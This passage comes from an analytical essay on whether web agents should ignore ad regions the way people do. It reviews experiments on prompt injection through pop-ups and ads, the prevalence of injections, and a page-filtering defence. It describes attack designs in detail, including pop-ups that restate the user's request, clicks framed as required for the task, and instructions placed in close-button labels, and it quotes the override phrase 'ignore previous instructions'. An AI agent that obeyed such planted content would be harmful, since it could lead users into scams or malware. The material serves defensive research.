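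Judging the recall notice by its position and appearance leads to the wrong decision. An agent that skips the ad slot may buy Alice a dangerous bow. An agent that gives the slot less weight may still catch the notice if it names the bow Alice wants, as Treisman's listeners caught words that fitted their passage. A fake recall from a rival seller would get through in the same way. The safest response is to treat the notice as a claim, check it with the maker or a safety regulator, and tell Alice. The agent should not call a phone number in the notice or enter Alice's details on a linked page just because the notice asks for them.

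Eve's review leaves the agent with the fewest options. The agent cannot do the task if it skips the reviews, and giving them all less weight would discount the honest ones along with Eve's. It has to read the reviews without obeying them, and authorship is the only one of the four cues that supports doing so. Software could remove only the hostile sentence, but it would have to read the review and make the same judgement.

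Banner blindness therefore doesn't help in any of these cases. It helps most with ordinary advertisements that are unrelated to the task and that the agent can ignore without getting stuck on the page.

### The argument for copying people

The case for giving agents something like banner blindness has six premises:

1. People skip regions that look like advertising because they have learned to expect little of use there.
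2. Skipping these regions protects people from hostile content.
3. Web agents lack this habit.
4. Attacks on agents gather in regions that an agent could recognise without reading them.
5. What an agent would miss in those regions is worth less than the harm it would avoid.
6. Attackers cannot cheaply move their attacks into regions that the agent still reads.

If all six premises are true, agents should learn to skip the same regions. The human experiments support the first premise, although people still glance at many ads, especially on phones. The third and fourth are factual claims about agents and attacks. The fifth depends on the task, since missing a discount would harm Alice much less than missing a recall. If the sixth is false, skipping may work well in tests but stop working once attackers learn about it.

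The second premise supplies the reason for taking people as a model at all. People browse pages full of advertisements every day and rarely come to harm. Their habit of not looking at ads may explain some of this, but people who do read an ad also know that it has no authority over them. If most of their safety comes from that knowledge, an agent that learned only to skip ads would lack most of what protects people.

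### Does skipping advertisements protect people?

Most evidence on this comes from studies of people who fell for malicious advertising. *Towards Measuring and Mitigating Social Engineering Software Download Attacks* (Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues, 2016) monitored web traffic for two months on a large academic network with tens of thousands of users. The study recorded 35,638 downloads of Windows programs, filtered out most routine updates, grouped similar downloads and examined samples from each group by hand. It attributed 2,004 downloads to social engineering, meaning that someone tricked the user into downloading harmful or unwanted software, and traced the pages that led the user to each one.

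| How the attack got the user's attention | Share of 2,004 downloads |
|---|---|
| Advertisement | 80.6% |
| Advertisement shown with search results | 7.3% |
| Search alone | 6.3% |
| Post on a forum, social network or similar site | 5.7% |

By contrast, the researchers identified only 26 drive-by downloads, in which a page exploits a browser flaw to install malware without the user's consent. This supports the second premise. Nearly all of the attacks they found needed the user to notice something and click on it, and most began with an advertisement, so someone who never looked at the ad would have avoided those attacks.

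Some kinds of attack begin with an ad more often than others. *Paid to Look Like Truth* cites a study of fraudulent survey pages in which only 13.3% of users had arrived through an ad. The traffic study also covers only attacks that worked, so it leaves out people who were shown the same ads and did nothing. It therefore does not show how many of them never looked at the ads and how many looked but were not fooled.

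Click rates give a rough idea of how many people look and decline. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports an experiment with four ads on the social network X that encouraged users to follow an account. The ads appeared 28,582 times and received 296 clicks, a rate of 1.04%, which is close to normal for the site. Some of the users who didn't click probably never looked. But ads on X appear among the posts people scroll through, and nearly all of Simonetti and Bigne's readers at least glanced at the ads inside an article. If people on X behave similarly, most of those who didn't click had glanced at the ad first. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different sites and tasks. The ads on X were also harmless, so people may have declined them more out of boredom than caution.

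Attackers' methods are better evidence that judgement protects people. Nelms and colleagues found that about 44% of the successful attacks impersonated something the user already knew, usually well-known software. One real example warned that the user's version of Java was out of date and had security risks. An attacker would have little reason to copy Java's logo if people installed whatever an advertisement told them to. Another 48.5% offered something the user wanted, typically a free game or utility with unwanted software bundled into it. These users accepted what looked like a good offer rather than mistaking the ad for an authority.

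### Who clicks on malicious advertisements

People seem most likely to click on an ad when it matches something they already want or worry about. The developer who wrote atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026) clicked on an ad in the YouTube app that imitated an iPhone's "Storage Full" alert. He knew his phone was running out of space, and he describes the click as a brief lapse of concentration. He reported the ad twice, and Google found nothing wrong with it.

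Nelms and colleagues note that attackers can create such matches deliberately, using search terms or the browsing history that websites keep in cookies to target ads. About 11% of the attacks in their study used a decoy, such as a flashy download button placed before the real one. Banner blindness gives little protection against such a button, because the user is looking for a download button in that part of the page.

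Personalised advertising can also send more scams to the people who respond to them. Horwitz reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, Meta's platforms show users about 15 billion ads a day that carry clear signs of fraud. People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest. Meta says the documents give a selective picture and that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. With this many scam ads, only a small fraction can succeed, but the total harm is still large. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

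Choosing websites carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026) describes a campaign in which scammers bought ads on at least 284 legitimate websites. Clicking on one opened a fake security warning that made the computer appear locked. The security company Netskope saw clicks at 619 of its customer organisations in about two weeks. According to TechSpot's *Fake "locked computer" alerts in Google Ads are tricking users* (2026), the scammers were trying to confuse people into calling a number on the screen, not to install anything. Anyone who skipped the ad, or clicked it but recognised the warning as fake, was safe.

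Some malicious ads work even on people who pay no attention to them. Confiant's *MAQ Index* (2026), a report from a company that sells protection against bad advertising, lists forced redirects, in which an ad sends the browser to another page on its own, among the main threats of the year. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) found a related practice in Chinese Android apps, where some of the full-screen ads that appear when an app opens count incidental interactions as clicks. Advertising networks then bill the advertiser as if the user had chosen to respond.

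None of these studies compares people who looked at a malicious ad with people who didn't, so we don't know how much of people's safety comes from not looking. The second premise is probably true in a limited form. Skipping ads protects people from attacks that need their attention, but it works least well when an ad matches their task. People who do look usually have the judgement to reject the ad.

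It is still unclear whether agents would benefit from skipping regions. A person who reads the fake Java warning still has a good chance of rejecting it. A model may encounter thousands of hostile instructions across all its users, so if it obeys even a few per cent of them, it could gain more than a person would from reading fewer. That gain would shrink as models got better at reading such instructions without obeying them, but missing a recall notice would do just as much harm as before.

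## Whether agents ignore the ads and pop-ups that people ignore

The argument that web agents should copy people assumes that agents lack banner blindness. Researchers have mostly tested this by putting an ad or pop-up on a page and counting how often the agent clicks on it. Clicks are an incomplete measure because they don't distinguish an agent that reads an ad and decides not to click from one that never took the ad in. They do show when something on a page can draw an agent away from its task. Most of the agents tested ran on models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced.

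### Pop-ups that repeat the user's request

In the best-known study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (November 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to the screens of agents built on five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attempted 72 easy tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of realistic websites, and 50 on OSWorld, which covers ordinary computer work such as changing a browser setting. Some agents saw only a screenshot, while others saw the accessibility tree and a screenshot with a numbered tag on each clickable element.

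On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Their task success rate fell by 47%, from about 35% to 18%. The testing software discarded these clicks, so no agent landed on a malicious page, and the whole drop came from distraction and wasted steps.

Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. With that instruction added in capital letters, GPT-4-Turbo working from screenshots on OSWorld clicked 96% of the time, compared with 93% without it. A longer warning, which also told the agents to ignore any instruction to click on something, reduced the click rate to 52%. With the same warning, GPT-4o on VisualWebArena still clicked about 60% of the time. The researchers suspect that the agents couldn't tell the pop-ups from the rest of the page, in which case telling them to ignore pop-ups would help little.

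The 86% rate came from pop-ups that opened with a short summary of the user's request and then told the agent where to click. A real attacker would rarely know the request. When a language model guessed it from the rest of the screen, the average rate fell to about a third, and the rate on VisualWebArena fell to 8%. A fake virus warning succeeded 90% of the time against the screenshot agent on OSWorld, but 1.1% of the time against GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. Blank pop-ups succeeded between 0% and 3.7% of the time.

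The box alone therefore attracted almost no clicks, and most of the pop-up's effect came from its words. Under Treisman's theory, we would expect attenuation to fail this way, with the most relevant words getting through. An ad label, which people use to dismiss things, had a much weaker effect on the agents. When the researchers replaced the pop-up's "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT", the agents still clicked more than 55% of the time in every set-up.

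Low click rates per step can also add up over a long task. In one test, the researchers repeated the warning at every step and then slightly reworded the pop-up to get around it. The agent clicked in 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues write that people would typically recognise and ignore pop-ups like these. That is plausible, since the pop-ups contained screen coordinates and were addressed to a machine, but the experiment didn't test any people. It shows that agents of 2024 were easy to mislead, but not how much easier than people.

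### Distractions with no attacker

Ordinary clutter could also distract an agent from its task. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,198 simulated screenshots. Each screenshot contained a distraction irrelevant to the user's goal, which was either a pop-up, a fake search result, an invented product among the recommendations or a chat message suggesting a different action. The model gave its next action, and the researchers recorded whether that action served the goal, followed the distraction or was impossible on that screen.

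Averaged over the four situations, GPT-4o followed the distraction 9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%. GLM-4v followed it most often, 28% of the time. GPT-4o did best with search results (2.4%) and worst with chat messages (19.1%). Pop-ups distracted GPT-4o 6.5% of the time, while GLM-4v accepted 59% of them.

These rates are mostly far below 86%, although a single screenshot is an easier test than a whole task. A follow-up experiment suggests that wording explains part of the gap. The researchers rewrote the pop-up's "accept" button so that it seemed to serve the user's goal as well as the distraction. In a small test with eight goals, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5% to 39%.

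The input format also affected how often the models followed pop-ups. When the researchers gave them a written list of the actions available on the screen along with the screenshot, GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.5% to 26% and Claude's from 12% to 22%, although GPT-4o almost stopped naming impossible actions. The list probably made every button easier to find, including the wrong ones. With product recommendations, however, the list made both models slightly less likely to choose the invented product.

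### Hostile ads and ordinary ads

The pop-up experiment gave the attacker more freedom than an advertiser has. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) limited the attacker to the text, picture and link that an advertiser can buy. The attacker did not know the user's request or which agent would see the ad. The researchers built a test server with ad designs based on Google's and used it to place ads on VisualWebArena's pages.

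They also included a control that the earlier pop-up study lacked, an ordinary ad for coffee. The table gives the attack success rate for five ads shown to agents that received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. For the coffee ad, "success" means a click.

| Content of the ad | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee ad | 0% | 0% |
| Command to drop the task and click | 0% | 0% |
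| Guess at the user's request | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Fake virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Click presented as necessary for the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

The first row is evidence against the premise that agents lack the human habit of ignoring ads, because neither agent ever clicked on the ordinary ad. But the agents don't seem to ignore ads the way people do. The same kind of ad got no clicks or a great many depending on what it said, so the agents must have been reading its text. A person with banner blindness would often have read neither the coffee ad nor the hostile one, whereas the agents apparently read both, rejected the coffee ad as irrelevant and believed the hostile one was important.

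In tests of GPT-4o with tagged screenshots, Wang and colleagues also varied where the ad appeared on the page. The hostile ad succeeded 94% of the time as a pop-up, 77% as a banner and 81% in the sidebar. The sidebar figure is hard to interpret because sites without a sidebar showed the ad as a pop-up instead. Even so, placing the ad where ads usually appear did little to protect the agent. Size had a larger effect. Shrinking the pop-up from 8% of the screen to 4% cut its success rate to 38%, while enlarging it to 12% had almost no effect.

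An instruction not to interact with advertisements left the rate at 92.6%. Only a warning that described the particular trick helped much, and only when it appeared next to the user's request, where it reduced the rate to 57%. The same warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced it to 89%. UI-TARS, which its developers trained specifically to operate screens, was much more resistant than the other models even without a warning, clicking 22% to 24% of the time on OSWorld's browser tasks. The researchers speculate that it stays more focused on its task.

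A user might not notice the click, because the agents usually returned to the task afterward and their success rates barely changed. In a real attack, the click would have opened a page under the attacker's control.

### Ads that match the task

Unlike the coffee ad, the ads that Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?* were related to the agents' tasks. They built a hotel-booking site with a large banner at the top and a sponsored hotel among the ordinary listings. Agents received ten requests, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and attempted each one ten times. Three models worked through Browser Use, open-source software that gives a model a parsed version of the page. A fourth agent, OpenAI's Operator, worked mainly from screenshots.

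In the first version of the site, the banner contained ordinary text. In a later version, the text was part of a picture, with a clickable button on top. The table shows the number of clicks in 100 runs.

| Model in Browser Use | Text banner | Sponsored hotel, with text banner | Image banner | Sponsored hotel, with image banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
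| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |

None of the four agents ignored advertising here. Operator clicked on the text banner 47 times and the sponsored hotel 20 times. Turning the banner into an image had no consistent effect. Claude clicked on about half as many ads, GPT-4o mostly shifted its clicks from the banner to the sponsored hotel, and Gemini clicked on more ads.

Many of these clicks may have been good decisions. The banner offered a romantic stay in Paris with a Valentine's discount, and most of the requests were for a romantic holiday. When the request was for something cheap, the three Browser Use models chose an unadvertised hotel at €139 a night in 90% to 100% of runs, rather than the banner's offer, which was €202 after the discount. They seem to have compared the ads with the other offers.

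In experiments by Benway and by Owens and colleagues, people missed many answers that were inside ads, even though they were looking for those answers. The agents used what the ads contained even when they didn't click on them. With the image banner, Claude often picked the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings, and every time it did, its explanation mentioned details from the banner. An agent is likely to use an ad that matches its task, and it is fairly clear that agents do this more than people. The size of the difference is unknown because no people used the hotel site.

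### Banners that agents miss

Agents overlook some banners. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) made a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and asked agents to do tasks such as taking out a digital subscription. Several things on the page led to the subscription form, including a "Subscribe" link in the header, an "Order Now" ad fixed to the bottom of the screen and banners down both sides.

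In 120 runs, the three Browser Use agents clicked the ad at the bottom 79 times and the header link 40 times, but never a side banner. Operator used the header link every time. People also neglect the sides of a page, but when the researchers changed the banners, they found that the agents' behavior had a different cause from human banner blindness.

The researchers first removed the ad at the bottom, and every agent switched to the header link. They then drew a button into the banner image, but no agent clicked it. When they placed a real button element over the image, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked it in seven of ten runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in five, while Operator still used the header link. They then added a text description of the banner outside the visible part of the page, where only software would find it. With this change, the three Browser Use agents each clicked a banner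 in at least nine of ten runs.

A person would see little difference between a drawn button and a real one, and would not see text placed outside the screen. The Browser Use agents missed the banners because nothing in the parsed page marked them as clickable. The agents were not avoiding ads in general, since the strip they clicked on most often was itself an ad. So whether agents miss a banner depends partly on how the advertiser builds it. The paper recommends real buttons and hidden text to advertisers who want agents to notice their banners, and an attacker could use the same methods.

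Operator worked from the image, so its behavior must have had another cause. It may have taken the first adequate option. The other agents showed the same tendency when the researchers put a discount code ten screens down a page and asked them to find it. They scrolled between 0.7 and 2.5 times on average, and none found it. An agent that stops early will miss some ads, along with useful content in the same places.

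The site also offered a prize draw that required a paid subscription. When the user asked to enter any available contest, GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The offer was an ordinary promotion with no hidden instruction, but it fitted the task and the agents missed its cost. Yet none of the three accepted a cookie notice full of exaggerated pressure, although Claude and Gemini accepted a plain one every time.

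### People and agents on the same websites

None of these experiments included people. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) did, comparing 29 people with five agents on dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they didn't intend to make. The researchers wrote a browser extension that added 123 dark patterns, of nine types, to 55 real shopping, travel, food and media sites as the pages loaded. They also created 313 tasks that would lead a user to these patterns.

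One type was the disguised ad, which imitated part of the site. On a pizza restaurant's page, for example, the extension added a button for starting an order, with a small "Sponsored" label. Another was the pop-up ad, which had a prominent button for more details and a less obvious one for closing it. An agent or person avoided an ad by not clicking what it promoted.

The human participants were 18 to 37 years old and shopped online at least once a week. Each completed 10 to 20 tasks in what the researchers told them was a simulated shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they had believed the dark patterns came from the websites.

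Two of the agents received only screenshots. The other three used Browser Use, which gave them screenshots and a parsed list of page elements. The table shows how often each agent avoided the two kinds of ad, and all nine types of dark pattern together.

| Person or agent | Input | Disguised ads | Pop-up ads | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Normal page | 60.0% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
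| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Screenshots | 83.9% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Anthropic's Computer Use (Claude Sonnet 4) | Screenshots | 83.9% | 65.5% | 62.4% |
| Browser Use (Claude Sonnet 4) | Screenshots and parsed elements | 46.7% | 93.1% | 66.0% |
| Browser Use (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Screenshots and parsed elements | 45.2% | 96.6% | 63.8% |
| Browser Use (GPT-5) | Screenshots and parsed elements | 69.0% | 100% | 68.3% |

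Overall, people and agents did about equally well. The screenshot-only agents avoided disguised ads more often than people did, while two of the Browser Use agents avoided them less often. The order was reversed for pop-ups.

Guo and colleagues looked through the recordings for an explanation. In some of the disguised ads, Browser Use had extracted the fake button as a page element but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it, so the model had less evidence that the button wasn't part of the site. A screenshot showed the button and its label together. Parsing helped with pop-ups, though, because it found close buttons that were hard to see in the image.

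Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both groups, so it can help check this. With screenshots alone, it avoided 83.9% of disguised ads and 65.5% of pop-ups. With Browser Use, it avoided 46.7% of disguised ads and 93.1% of pop-ups. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software around it, which includes the input format. But GPT-5 used the same parser and avoided 69.0% of disguised ads, so the missing label cannot be the whole explanation. A stronger model may need the label less.

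All of these differences are uncertain because each percentage for a single type of ad comes from only about 30 encounters. The researchers found strong evidence that the pattern across the nine types varied between people and agents, but no difference between any two of them on a single type was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results therefore don't establish that agents are better or worse than people at avoiding either kind of ad.

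In the interviews, one participant said of anything that pops up, "my automatic instinct, even if it's good for me, is to close it". Others said they dismissed pop-ups without reading more than a few words. This habit works well against pop-ups with an obvious way to close them, but less well against disguised ads, 40% of which people clicked on.

Ignoring ads and pop-ups helps little with the two dark patterns that people and agents avoided least often. People avoided preselected options 44.1% of the time, and agents avoided them between 13.3% and 36.7% of the time. When a site hid an extra fee behind a link, people opened the link 17.6% of the time and agents between 8.3% and 14.7%. These designs work because the user pays too little attention to something while making a purchase, so an agent that skipped more of the page could do even worse.

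*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a much larger gap between agents and people. It tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns, 600 of them generated and 100 from real websites. The dark patterns steered agents towards the designer's goal in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. *SusBench* used different tasks and a different mixture of dark patterns, which may explain the disagreement. *DECEPTICON* covers unwanted spending, notifications and loss of privacy in general, so its overall figures cannot settle how agents and people compare on ads and pop-ups. But they make it risky to conclude from *SusBench* that agents and people are equally easy to manipulate.

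### Results from newer models

Pop-ups still work on some newer models. The fake shortcut in Villa and Tan's 2026 test succeeded in most attempts against GPT-5.4 mini, a small model much more recent than those in the 2024 experiment. Like the pop-ups in that experiment, it presented the click as a way to get the task done.

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, May 2026) tested three small models on 200 tasks involving deceptive pop-ups, buttons and ads. Without any added defence, Qwen3-VL-4B clicked on a deceptive element in 2% of tasks, GLM-4.6V-Flash in 4% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 23.5%. But the first two completed only 6.5% and 9.5% of their tasks, while UI-TARS completed 43.5%. A model that rarely manages to click on the right element will also rarely click on a deceptive one, so a low attack success rate can make a weak agent look safe.

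Anthropic's tests indicate that the largest current models obey planted instructions far less often. But a model can refuse every instruction in an ad and still take the ad's claims into account. The third premise of the argument about copying people is therefore only partly true. Agents already reject many irrelevant ads, but they seem to read them first, and unlike people, they don't tend to dismiss ads that look useful.

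### Simulating a shopper

A model may have learned that people ignore ads and still not ignore them itself. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano to predict who would click on a real ad for a jelly product. For each prediction, the model received the ad's text and picture and a short description of a shopper, including age, sex and income. It made one prediction for each of the 974,423 times the ad had appeared over a week in April 2026.

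Real people had clicked 3,578 times, or 0.37% of the time. The model predicted a click rate of at least 93%, or between 910,634 and 947,516 clicks, depending on how much detail the description contained.

Those predictions came from a version of the prompt that didn't mention banner blindness. In their usual prompt, the researchers told the model that most users ignore ads and that it should not assume a click. In their best version, they also said that younger adults tend to ignore banners more than older adults do. With that version, predictions for each group of shoppers on each day were off by 26% on average. When the model had the same detailed descriptions of the shoppers, its average error was 110 clicks if it was given a typical click rate and 38 if it was given the loose comparison between age groups.

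The model could therefore use the idea of banner blindness when the prompt supplied it, but didn't do so unprompted. The study tested one small model on one advertising campaign. The researchers compared their prompts on the same week of data, so the best prompt might do less well on another campaign. Small changes in wording altered the average error by 8% to 30%.

This result doesn't show that a web agent would click on 93% of the ads it sees. The model in this experiment saw only the ad, with no web page and no task. A web agent sees the ad among many other things it could click on, and has a reason to choose one of them. It is also easy to confuse whether a person would click on an ad with whether the product might appeal to them. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment never clicked on the coffee ad, but they used different models, so the comparison is loose.

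The two jobs also have different standards of success. A simulated shopper should make the mistakes a real shopper would make, so if Alice would overlook an ad for exactly the bow she wants, an accurate simulation of her overlooks it too. An agent acting for Alice should get her the right bow, even if she would have missed the ad. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents could stand in for people when designers test a website for manipulation, and human-like inattention would help with that. It would help an agent acting for Alice only where the text she overlooks is more likely to mislead the agent than to help it.

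## What an agent gains and loses by leaving regions unread

An agent that leaves a region unread escapes any attack in it but misses anything useful there. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely each is and how much is at stake. Five quantities give a rough answer:

- p is the chance that the region holds an attack.
- h is the chance that the attack works if the agent reads it.
- L is the user's loss if the attack works.
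- q is the chance that the region holds something the task needs.
- V is the value of that thing to the user.

Reading the region brings an expected loss of p × h × L and an expected benefit of q × V. The agent should therefore leave it unread when

p × h × L > q × V

Suppose Alice's agent comes to an ad slot beside the bow she wants. The figures in this example are illustrative. One slot in 10,000 holds an attack (p = 0.0001), the attack works one time in ten (h = 0.1), and a successful attack costs Alice $5,000. The expected loss from reading the slot is $0.05. One slot in 100 holds something useful, such as a discount code (q = 0.01), that saves her $2. The expected benefit is $0.02, so the agent should skip the slot. If the attack works on a better model only one time in a hundred (h = 0.01), the expected loss falls to $0.005 and the agent should read the slot. The expected loss equals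 the expected benefit when h is 0.04.

Alice can also change the answer by limiting what the agent may do, since every safeguard on its actions weakens the case for skipping regions. If it has to ask her before spending more than $500, and this caps her loss at that amount, the expected loss at the original h of 0.1 falls to $0.005.

Rare but valuable information can matter more than the discount codes. Suppose one slot in 100,000 holds a genuine recall notice that would stop Alice from buying a bow that could injure her, and avoiding the injury is worth $10,000. That adds $0.10 to the expected benefit, which is more than the whole expected loss in the first version of the example. But V should count only information the agent can't easily find elsewhere. If the agent already checks the maker's website for recalls, the notice in the ad slot adds little.

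### How common are injected instructions?

A survey by Khodayari and colleagues gives a starting point for p. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. With that figure for p and the original values for everything else, Alice's expected loss would be $0.004, so her agent should read the slot.

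Even this overstates the danger, because few of these injections could cost anyone $5,000. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. More than half (8,894) tried to disrupt the AI, usually by telling it to produce nonsense such as random numbers. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 tried to extract confidential information, and nine of those asked for the AI's own instructions. If L is the cost of a theft, p has to be the chance of an attempted theft, which on this evidence is far below eight in a million. A p that covers every kind of injection has to be paired with the average loss across all of them, and Alice's loss would usually be a spoiled answer.

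The count is a lower bound, however. The search would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, or inside images. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and a hostile site can show its instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents. Google, which searched several versions of the same archive, notes that the archive also leaves out most social media.

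The archive is least informative about advertising. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined ads from more than 30 advertising networks and exchanges and found that they do not survive scraping, the process that collects pages for archives and training data. Archived sidebars are therefore missing most of their ads. In the survey, 69% of the 236 injections that a visitor could see were at the top left of the page, and no more than 1.3% were in sidebars or footers. Because of the missing ads, these figures are almost no evidence about whether the regions that banner blindness covers are safer than the rest of the page.

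An average also hides large differences between sites. The injections in Common Crawl came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. They were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, but shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates, even some popular ones. An agent that mostly shops will therefore face a different p from one that mostly reads encyclopedias.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in its February 2026 scan than in its November 2025 scan. Most of what it found was still crude, including pranks, attempts to influence AI search results and apparent experiments by website owners. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, so a value of p from 2025 may soon be too low.

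### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also provide estimates of h from trials in which models summarised pages containing real injections. Small open models complied in 4.2% of trials, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized open models and closed commercial ones in 0.6%. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, only the small models would benefit from skipping the slot, and the benefit would be slight.

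In their comparison of page formats, models complied least often when they received the raw response from the website. But 25.8% of those trials ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish. Comparing a structured snapshot of the page with plain text is fairer, because errors were rare with both. Compliance was 1.1% with the snapshot and 3.9% with plain text.

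Recognising an attack did not always prevent it from working. The closed models pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials, but in six cases across all the models, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

These rates come only from summarising tasks, and most of the injections weren't written by skilled attackers. Alice's agent should skip the slot at the 17.6% success rate that Anthropic's testers achieved against Claude Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards, but read it at the 3.8% they achieved against Claude Opus 5. Combining Anthropic's h with the survey's p would be wrong, though, because the common attacks are mostly weak and the strong ones are presumably much rarer.

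### Keeping only the lines a task needs

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a web agent that ignores parts of a page based on its task. At each step, the software numbers the lines of the page's accessibility tree and gives them to a small model, along with the user's request. The small model returns the numbers of the lines that the next action might need. The software replaces the rest with notes such as "pruned 181 lines" and passes the result to a larger model, which chooses the action. The filter starts afresh at each step, so a line it removed earlier can come back.

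The small model reads every line, including those deleted before the larger model reads the page. It can only return line numbers, which limits the danger. An attack that fools it can keep its own text in the page or remove something useful, but cannot make the model click on anything.

In Kerboua and colleagues' tests without attacks, the filter removed about half of each page and reduced task success modestly. With GPT-4.1 as the larger model and GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, success fell from 53.6% to 51.5% on WorkArena, a set of routine office tasks such as ordering equipment, and from 36.5% to 32.3% on WebArena. With the newer GPT-5-mini as the filter, success was 53.2% on WorkArena and 39.6% on WebArena. A better filter does seem to miss less, but each figure has a standard error of between two and three percentage points, so chance could explain most of these differences.

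Filtering saved between 16% and 31% of the cost of processing text, but the extra model slowed each step, from an average of 2.5 seconds to 10.1 on WorkArena. The savings are small compared with the other quantities in the decision rule. At the price the researchers used for the larger model, skipping a region of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) saves a fifth of a cent.

The security test used 114 tasks on WebArena's forum and two kinds of attack. Each attack included an instruction for the agent to visit another address to verify its identity. The instruction appeared either in a banner image and its text description or in a pop-up, in text that the agent would read but a person wouldn't see. An attack succeeded if the agent tried to go to the address.

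The filter in this test had extra instructions to watch for attacks and remove malicious content. To separate the effect of filtering from that of being warned, the researchers also tested an agent that was warned to be careful but read the whole page.

| Attack | What the agent received | GPT-4.1: attack success | GPT-4.1: task success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attack success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: task success |
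|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole page | – | 51.8% | – | 61.4% |
| None | Whole page and warning | – | 50.9% | – | 58.8% |
| None | Filtered page | – | 51.8% | – | 61.4% |
| Banner | Whole page | 32.4% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 55.2% |
| Banner | Whole page and warning | 32.1% | 39.2% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Banner | Filtered page | 0.9% | 42.1% | 2.6% | 51.8% |
| Pop-up | Whole page | 90.4% | 0% | 81.6% | 2.6% |
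| Pop-up | Whole page and warning | 73.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Pop-up | Filtered page | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

With the filter, GPT-4.1 hardly ever obeyed the hostile banner, while the warning alone made almost no difference to how often it did. Task success was 34.8% with the whole page, 39.2% with the warning alone and 42.1% with the filter. With only 114 tasks, the three-point gap between the warned and filtered agents could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the filter helped GPT-4.1 finish more tasks.

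Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much less to gain. The warning alone stopped every attack of both kinds, and a few attacks succeeded with the filter. Zero successes in 114 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, which is still below the 4% at which skipping becomes worthwhile in the example. GPT-4.1's rate with the same warning was 32.1%, far above that threshold, so it should skip the banner even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet should read it.

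Another banner replaced the user's request with a similar one for the same forum. This should be hard for a relevance filter to catch, because the hostile text resembles the task. On GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded 66.4% of the time with the whole page, 44.7% with the warning and 0.9% with the filter. Task success was 5.3%, 33.6% and 47.4% respectively, so here the filter did help the agent finish its work. But because the attack was so close to the task, the small model was probably recognising it as an attack rather than discarding it as irrelevant, which means the experiment only partly tests inattention.

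The few banner attacks that succeeded were mostly on nearly empty pages, such as an error page or a page with a single image, where the attack made up most of the text and the filter had little else to keep.

### The pop-up that stayed open

The filtered agents almost never obeyed the pop-up, but they completed only about 2% of their tasks. The small model had removed the pop-up from the text, but the pop-up stayed on the screen and blocked everything behind it. The larger model kept trying to use the blocked page, with no sign of what was in the way.

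The attack made this worse by putting its instructions in the label of the close button. The filter could either show the larger model both the button and the instructions or hide both. Claude with only a warning could see the button, ignore the instructions and sometimes carry on, which is probably why it completed 20.2% of its tasks. Many genuine pop-ups have a plain close button, which a filter could keep while removing the rest. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the hostile text from the button's label before the larger model sees it.

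For a blocking pop-up, q in the decision rule is close to 1, because the agent almost certainly needs the close button, and V is the value of the whole task. If finishing the purchase is worth $20 to Alice, an agent with the example's p and L should never leave the pop-up entirely unread, because the expected loss from reading it would be only $0.50 even if every attack worked.

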